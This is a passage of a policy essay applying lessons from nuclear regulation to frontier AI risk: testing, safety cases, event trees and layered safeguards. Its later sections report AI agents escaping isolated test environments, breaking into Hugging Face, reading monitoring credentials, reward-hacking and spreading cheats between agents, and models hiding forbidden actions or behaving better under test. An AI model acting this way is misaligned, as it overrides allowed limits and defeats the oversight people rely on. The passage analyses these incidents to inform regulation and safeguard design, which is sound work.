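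Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American nuclear plants. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. On recent projects, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. This is good evidence that poor construction management matters, but the categories overlap, because a company may hire extra supervisors either because its site is badly run or because regulators require more inspections and paperwork.

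International comparisons also point to several causes. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Among US plants finished before the Three Mile Island accident, those begun in 1972 cost roughly three times as much as those begun in 1967. Rules adopted after the accident cannot explain that rise, although earlier ones might. In South Korea, where one state-owned company repeatedly built similar reactors, costs fell.

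Critics of that study objected that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures and that the study left out interest during construction, which can be a large part of the total cost. In 2012, Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Some of the country's savings may therefore have come from inadequate checks.

American electricity companies had begun to abandon reactors well before Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner report that by September 1974 companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. Companies also cut back on coal plants, but they cut back more on reactors, which require more money up front.

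The Vogtle project in Georgia shows how these causes can combine. Its two newest reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, and a supplier delivered faulty prefabricated sections. Regulation also contributed, because the designer had to revise the building around the reactor to meet new requirements, including a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes.

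Safety rules explain a substantial part of the cost of reactors, but nobody has convincingly measured how much. Changing a rule halfway through construction probably wastes more money than setting a strict one at the start. Even a precise figure for the cost of regulation would not show that the rules were excessive, because some of the money made reactors safer.

### Weighing the harm that precautions do

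Most official versions of the precautionary principle require the comparison that the nuclear studies make. Critics nonetheless often present these studies as evidence against the principle itself, as the title of the 2019 Japanese study does. COMEST and the European Commission both told decision-makers to consider the drawbacks of precautionary action. *The precautionary principle and responsible risk management* (Randegger, 2006), a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, called for every precautionary decision to begin with a broad analysis of costs and benefits, including the risks of avoiding a product.

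In 2011 a German government ethics commission recommended closing the country's reactors within a decade, partly because less dangerous sources of energy could replace them. Requiring safer replacements was sensible, but the government had already shut the oldest reactors in March, before the commission reported, and coal replaced much of their output. A government that applied this condition strictly would have closed coal plants first, and reactors only as cleaner sources became available. Comparing the risks of the alternatives would also have favoured much earlier action on asbestos, since extracting dust from a workroom is a modest precaution against a fatal disease.

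If defenders of the principle dismiss every bad outcome as a misuse, no evidence could ever count against it. Officials decide under pressure after an accident, when the danger from a reactor is obvious and nobody can name the people coal smoke will kill. If they regularly forget half of what the principle requires, the principle has a practical defect. Strong versions are more open to this criticism because they keep an activity stopped regardless of the harm the stoppage causes.

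Nuclear regulators are also badly placed to make the comparison. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has no mandate to consider deaths from the smoke of the power station that replaces a reactor. A government can ask its energy and health ministries to estimate those deaths while the review continues, and use the estimate to decide how many reviewers to hire and which reactors to examine first.

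## When uncertainty about AI should trigger action

Researchers can compare deaths from coal smoke with deaths from reactor accidents because both technologies have operated for decades. They have no comparable record for the gravest harms frontier AI might cause. The two that dominate the debate are that AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon and that people could lose control of the systems themselves. COMEST supports precaution when five conditions hold: the uncertainty is considerable, the harm is plausible, the harm would be grave, research cannot settle the question soon, and acting later would be much harder.

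### Help with biological weapons

The hypothesis is that an AI system could enable people with modest scientific training to obtain and spread a dangerous pathogen. Doing this takes practical skill as well as published knowledge. Scientists learn much of that skill in the laboratory, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions might teach a beginner some of the practical skill that a textbook can't.

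In 2025 OpenAI tested for this ability in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run software. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the system, like older models, beat the average human score of 40 per cent on questions about virus experiments that had gone wrong. It also outscored about four-fifths of PhD-level specialists on questions about know-how that experts rarely write down. It did worse than the median of 19 scientists at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, and outside experts found that it gave no significant help with designing new biological threats.

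Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, mainly for people with some laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set such a person back months. The main dispute is therefore whether good answers would lead to a working weapon.

A controlled trial could measure this more directly, by having beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without an AI system. This uncertainty is easier to reduce than the uncertainty about pig viruses was. But a trial takes months, and developers have often released a more capable model by the time it ends. COMEST's condition on research holds, though less clearly than the others.

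Whether delay makes the harm harder to control depends on who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can quickly tighten the model's safeguards. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

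### Loss of human control

In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes one way people could lose control of AI. A model with wide access to an organisation's computers could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely. In the extreme version of the hypothesis, systems more capable than people pursue aims that nobody gave them, and people can no longer correct or stop them.

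Models already break rules on a smaller scale. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its models had, in rare cases, taken clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaved most as the company intended. But the company warned that its methods might not prevent a catastrophe with much more advanced systems.

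These incidents make it plausible that a capable system will act against its instructions, but they are far from showing that humanity could permanently lose control. Experts disagree about how far to extrapolate from them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That share is not an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. The paper acknowledges that most experts who give such warnings consider the risk unclear, not high.

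Loss of control meets the condition on delay almost by definition, because people cannot correct a system they no longer control. Research is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in time, because tests on today's models provide limited evidence about more capable ones, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual.

Both harms therefore warrant precaution, but the conditions don't determine how much. The evidence on biological weapons is more direct, while a loss of control could be worse and permanent. If more burdensome remedies require stronger evidence, as Alan Randall's version of the principle suggests, safeguards and monitoring are easy to justify for both harms, but a permanent ban needs a much stronger case.

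### Safeguards for abilities that a developer cannot rule out

AI developers have written a form of precaution into their own policies by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them or the developer can't rule out that it has. The second condition makes the thresholds precautionary. Japan's nuclear regulator uses the same logic when it treats a geological fault as active because the operator can't show otherwise.

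Anthropic first acted on such a threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that its previous model didn't need stronger safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on the important tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for those safeguards. Anthropic later explained that the threshold concerned a model's ability to help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

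Anthropic's automatic filters check questions and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so a thief would need longer to copy such a large file and staff would have more time to notice. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, so a determined government might still get through.

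If the safeguards were unnecessary, they used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, but leaving them out when they were needed could have contributed to mass deaths. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, which is the kind of review COMEST recommended.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the rating although it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and soon gave GPT-5 the same rating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the ChatGPT agent decision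 in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

OpenAI's reasoning addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the last one. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, so later improvements that might each look minor could together carry a model across it. A developer that waits for one alarming jump might cross the threshold without seeing one.

In both cases the developer had to produce the evidence and also judged it, whereas an applicant for a reactor licence has to convince a regulator. No outside body could have stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing these models if their answer had been less cautious.

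### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of testing

By April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the company had changed its policy to give more weight to an overall judgement of risk, though the policy still required it to say whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Early signs of the new model's abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely.

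Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive use. This was partly prevention rather than precaution, because testers had observed the ability and only its consequences were uncertain. The company's policy did not require the restriction, so Anthropic had to act outside the policy's list of thresholds. Such a list can omit a danger, just as a reactor's design basis can omit a flood.

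Anthropic's tests were also becoming less useful. Mythos Preview got top scores on many of the most concrete tests, and a test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models still fail it. Once models pass, a developer must either keep safeguards in place or rely on its own judgement. Anthropic kept its safeguards for known biological weapons, saying it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold.

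Anthropic's threshold for AI research was compressing two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. That judgement relied partly on trends in past performance, which the company called noisy and backward-looking. If AI systems speed up AI research, a developer that waits to measure the full effect will have less time to respond. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that the company failed to publish its analysis of the model's risks when its policy required.

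Anthropic later found a less restrictive approach. It says it released the same new model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Companies made all these decisions under policies they can rewrite. The laws now in force compel them to do fairly little. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to justify doing so. Both laws let a developer release a model without first persuading a regulator that it is safe.

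President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the federal government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Another proposal would make testing compulsory, but a comment in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The NRC, by contrast, can still refuse a reactor licence after its deadline passes.

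Anthropic proposed a stricter system the same month that would require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but proposes legislation based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them:

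- Developers would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

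The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

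Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a published model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, so the waiting period would not be enough by itself. Its value also depends on whether evaluators can learn something important about an AI model in 60 days.

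In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts they would restrain an uncooperative company. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps its own policy alongside it. A developer could likewise give a regulator a document that meets the legal requirements but not use it to make decisions.

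Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that did.

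| Response | What the developer must do | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| California and EU laws | Publish policies or test models, and report incidents | The developer can release the model |
| Amodei's plan | Assess risks, accept testing, wait, and meet safety thresholds | The government may block the model, and the developer can't advance further until it meets the thresholds |
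| Sanders and Casar's rules for advanced AI | Obtain federal approval | The developer can't deploy the system |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Not build it | The ban applies regardless of the evidence |

Amodei's plan divides the burden of proof. The government would need grounds to block a particular model, but the developer would have to show that it had met the safety thresholds. Sanders and Casar's approval system resembles reactor licensing. Their ban on superintelligent systems is stricter than the Wingspread statement, because the ban would apply even if a developer showed that such a system was safe.

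The bill's scope is uncertain. An early summary defined superintelligence as matching or exceeding human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, while the sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to exceeding them in most domains. The bill would also immediately halt certain other AI abilities, including the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. In the same press release, the sponsors warn that models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Their warning supports the complaint in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that systems already in use have traits the bill would ban.

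### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody can say how large that risk is. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that now covers any threat to humanity's existence, not only environmental damage. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from threats.

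The first part of this argument is contested. The judges in the MOX plant and pulp mills cases did not go as far as calling the precautionary approach binding custom. In 2011 a chamber of the MOX tribunal noted a trend towards making it so, which implies that the process was not complete. The right to life is a firmer basis. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private companies. But a government could reply that a danger nobody can estimate is not reasonably foreseeable.

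Druzin and his co-authors also rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero. That standard is too weak, since almost no risk is zero, and Germany's Constitutional Court asked for more in the CERN case. The AI tests and incidents of the past two years support the argument better than the bare possibility of extinction does. Even if the argument establishes a duty to regulate, a government would still have to decide whether to pass a disclosure law or a ban.

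### The case against stronger measures

Some critics consider the harms too speculative to justify restrictions. This objection is stronger against a burdensome measure than a light one. It is also stronger for the risk of extinction than for biological weapons, where testers have measured some of the relevant skills. It has little force against Anthropic's filters, but a lot against prison sentences for building systems whose dangers nobody has yet observed.

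Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would end all deaths from cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year. A 126-day delay would then result in about 3.5 million more deaths, or 0.04 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points.

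On the same assumption, a 20-year ban would lead to 200 million deaths, and would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 2.4 percentage points to offset them. Nobody can credibly estimate how much the short delay or the ban would reduce that chance, and less advanced AI might provide some of the cures anyway. But someone could reasonably accept the short delay and reject the ban on the same evidence.

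Competition with China is another objection to the United States slowing down alone. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day waiting period would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and would also seek cooperation with China on safety. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. The objection is weaker if the main danger is loss of control, because an uncontrollable system would be no safer if an American company built it.

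Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan would let established developers write rules that keep others out, and would not protect against a bad regulator. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation but objects to letting the industry design it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

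The size limits in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most start-ups, but the rules could still discourage a company from growing large enough to challenge the leaders. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for legislators to take advice from people outside the industry, but it doesn't make the company's evidence about its own models false.

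## Which nuclear methods could work for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties. A newer group covers how governments regulate nuclear power stations and other dangerous industries, and Hatz finds these works fairly optimistic that governments can adapt proven methods to AI.

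Comparing AI with nuclear power stations avoids a common objection to comparing it with nuclear weapons. Critics point out that governments control nuclear weapons centrally, that physics limits who can build them, and that they do their harm in single, unmistakable events. AI differs in all three respects. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) accepts this criticism and compares an AI disaster to a reactor meltdown instead. Whether that comparison holds depends on the nuclear safety method, because each method needs something that may be missing in AI.

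### Proving that a model is safe

Reactor licensing works because a company has to apply before the danger begins, the company and the regulator know roughly what counts as evidence, and an official can refuse. No official in California or the European Union has that power over AI models. A legislature could grant it fairly easily, but it would be harder to decide when a developer must apply and what should count as evidence.

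Several researchers want governments to require "affirmative safety". Hatz describes this as requiring developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. Miotti would apply the rule to training, so a company would have to present its evidence before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Miotti objects that companies' own policies treat a model as safe until auditors show that it is dangerous. This criticism is not quite fair to Anthropic and OpenAI, which added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger, though each company still judged its own evidence.

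A reactor becomes dangerous when it starts up, so the law requires full proof of safety before startup. An AI model can do harm long before its developer releases it. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. A licence required only for public release would therefore come too late. The nearest equivalent to starting up a reactor is letting a model run software and take actions, even in a test.

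The developer's evidence would probably be a safety case, as it is for a British reactor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases. A safety case is easiest to write when the developer can argue that the model is not capable of causing the harm. Once tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would not attempt the harm even if it could. Nobody has a reliable way to establish that a model would not attempt the harm, because it may behave well only when it detects a test.

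Miotti raises the central objection to any such proof, which is that no company has safeguards that provably remove dangerous abilities from a model. If that is true, requiring affirmative safety would in effect ban highly capable models until researchers learn how to produce the evidence. German law can likewise block a reactor when scientists call for a precaution that engineers cannot yet build. Miotti would welcome such a ban for the largest models and also proposes a worldwide cap on computing power. A developer could reasonably reply that if nobody can obtain a licence, legislators should debate the requirement as a ban.

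Nuclear regulators have never demanded proof beyond doubt, so a less drastic version is possible. A regulator could approve a narrow claim, for example that one model is safe enough for one use, with specified tools and no internet access. Reactor licences set similar limits, such as a maximum power. The developer would have to apply again before giving the model more freedom. This is feasible for today's models in closely confined settings, but it would help little with a system capable enough to get around its restrictions.

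Even a narrow safety case can be weaker than it looks. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If a case rests on ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each claim would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely. Real claims are seldom independent, so the overall probability is itself unreliable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a safety case is also not meant to cover every possible risk, and they would use it alongside separate estimates of how harm could happen.

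A regulator must also be able to judge the argument. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that AI regulators have limited expertise and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. It recommends starting with broad principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as the regulator learns. Britain's duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable is a principle of this kind. It would catch failures to take inexpensive precautions, such as switching on a monitoring system the company already owns, but it would not settle whether a very advanced model is safe.

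The linear no-threshold model has no counterpart in AI, because nobody has measured the effects of a large AI catastrophe or agreed on a unit of exposure.

### An event tree with unknown branches

A numerical safety goal is useful only if analysts can estimate whether a system meets it. For reactors, they do this with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, explain that PRA assumes analysts can list the ways a system might fail. That is a poor assumption for an AI model that can attempt almost any task on a computer.

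A simple event tree shows where the difficulty is. Suppose a company gives AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, a million tasks a year that are all too hard to complete honestly. To cause a disaster, an agent would have to break a rule, escape its isolated environment, avoid detection by monitors and staff, and then do something that people cannot undo.

| What goes wrong | Chance in this example | Status of the figure |
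|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks a rule to finish its task | 7 in 100 | Measured, for one model and one kind of task |
| The isolated environment fails to hold it | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Guessed |
| Monitors and staff do not stop it in time | 1 in 10 | Guessed |
| People cannot regain control or repair the harm | 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 | Unknown |

The first figure comes from Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, and the others are invented. Multiplying them gives a disaster rate between once in 14 years and once in 1.4 billion years, which is a factor of 100 million. The last branch alone accounts for a factor of a million, so an analyst could make the company pass or fail almost any safety goal by choosing a figure for that branch.

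Even the measured figure is less reliable than a pump's failure rate. It describes how often agents working alone cheated on a programming problem, which is much less serious than breaking out of a test environment. It also varies greatly with the circumstances, rising to 94 per cent in Vaid's experiments when agents could see that a teammate had cheated and got away with it.

Researchers cannot measure the last branch directly, because they would have to let people lose control of an AI system, which is the disaster they want to prevent. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes using contained simulations to test for warning signs, such as models pursuing hidden aims while appearing to obey, or groups of models cooperating to get round restrictions. Researchers could use such tests to judge whether one model is more worrying than another,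 but not to estimate how often the behaviour would lead to permanent harm outside the simulation.

Others have tried to adapt PRA itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why failure rates do not carry over to AI. An engineer can draw a diagram of a power grid, look up how often each generator and circuit breaker fails, and combine the figures. Researchers cannot divide a modern AI model into parts this way, and the model may fail in a way that is missing from the diagram. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

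Assessors can place the probability of harm in a broad band, covering roughly a factor of ten or more, instead of giving an exact figure. They examine an AI model's abilities, knowledge and access, trace how each might lead to harm, and record the assumptions behind every estimate. The broad bands avoid the false precision that Harold Lewis's group found in the Reactor Safety Study, and critics can read the recorded assumptions and see which ones to challenge. But assessors still have to choose a band for events that have never happened.

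Murray and colleagues get closer to the nuclear method in estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers might do. They break the estimate into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack. Experts estimate each part first without AI and then with a model of known ability, and a computer simulation combines their estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, though it describes the field as still at an early stage.

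Hacking suits this approach because there are many past attacks to learn from. That advantage may not last, because Jackson and colleagues warn that as attackers come to use AI routinely, nobody will know how much damage they would have done without it. They also report that most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, and an ability that helps an attacker with one step may well help with the next. Nuclear analysts faced the same problem with common-cause failures.

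The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls on developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it means. Developers could still use risk models to compare safety measures, as the NRC used PRA after 1979. For example, they could estimate whether better isolation or better monitoring would reduce a given risk more. Using a numerical risk limit to decide whether an AI model may be released would require far better figures for the last branch.

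### Do AI safeguards fail independently?

Layers of protection become more attractive when nobody can calculate the risk, and AI companies have adopted the nuclear industry's term for them, "defense in depth". Greg Brockman of OpenAI writes that the company is designing systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe (*The Defender's Window*). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports layers because no single safety technique is dependable enough, then examines whether the techniques share weaknesses. If they do, adding more of them helps little, just as a fourth identical pump adds little protection against a flaw shared by the first three.

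The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented test so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

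Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so they could make cheating look like success. They already had answers that would have earned full marks, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found those answers. Many noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while a few refused.

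The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

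OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened at each layer:

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar rule-breaking |
| Isolation | Agents reached one another and the internet, both through the same internal service |
| Monitoring | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
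| Staff response | Staff saw warning signs from late May but did not grasp their significance |

Two barriers that looked separate depended on the same software, much as the emergency systems at Browns Ferry depended on cables that ran side by side. The access to security credentials is also worrying, because a system that can interfere with its own monitor may defeat two layers at once.

OpenAI was testing what the models could do, so it ran them without many of the protections its customers' versions have. The incident therefore does not show that layers of protection are useless for AI. In later tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how good the monitors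 are, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve them.

Independence is harder to achieve with AI agents than with pumps, because agents can tell each other how to get past a safeguard. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its isolation. If they can't communicate, about one will get out on average. If they share everything they learn, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds a gap, and then all 1,200 can use it.

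Vaid studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. They could report the fault, submit honest work and fail, or cheat, which their instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

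In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the other agents could still see the rejected work, and 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Although the reviewer would presumably have caught most of these cheats too, the layer of protection behind it would face more attempts because rejected cheats prompted new ones. Hiding rejected work from other agents might be a better safeguard than a more accurate reviewer.

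Warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat as valid work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other work. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

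AI developers could use diversity as nuclear engineers do, by having different models check one another. This has some support, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while most agents running several other models copied the cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so developers can't assume that a model that is reliable in one setting will be reliable in another.

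Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models were given 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance. Taking a majority vote among five models improved results less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites research that found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself.

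Adding AI checkers is therefore likely to bring less safety than multiplying their failure rates suggests, and the gap may grow. At least one layer should work without any model's judgement, such as a computer with no physical connection to the internet or a limit on what an agent can spend. Developers can also test their layers more easily than nuclear operators can. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1 attack in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a miss, a modest number for software. The result covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

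### Reporting, inspection and peer review

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread how much water the reactor held. They recovered in time. Nobody passed an effective warning to Three Mile Island, where operators made the same mistake 18 months later after a similar valve stuck open.

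American plants must now report significant events to the NRC within hours, and the agency has long stationed its own inspectors at each site. AI has the beginnings of a reporting system, as California, New York and the European Union require large developers to report serious incidents. Hatz mentions a proposal that developers should decide in advance what counts as serious. If only actual damage counts, regulators will not hear about near misses, such as the unauthorised communication that an OpenAI team noticed in May. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. A shared reporting system might have revealed the pattern earlier.

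Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Fukushima, citing research that blames Japan's nuclear governance for the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. OpenAI's account describes something less deliberate, in which the people who saw the first signs and the people who led the later response had different information. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

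Outside investigators had unusually good access to the Hugging Face incident, but on OpenAI's terms. Three researchers spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, excluded the question of whether its safeguards had worked, and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The researchers could not run the model that was mainly responsible. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and says it stands by its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting the report, it kept in mind that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

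NRC inspectors can inspect a nuclear plant without the operator's invitation. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. Dario Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies would come closer to the nuclear arrangement if the evaluators answered to a public authority.

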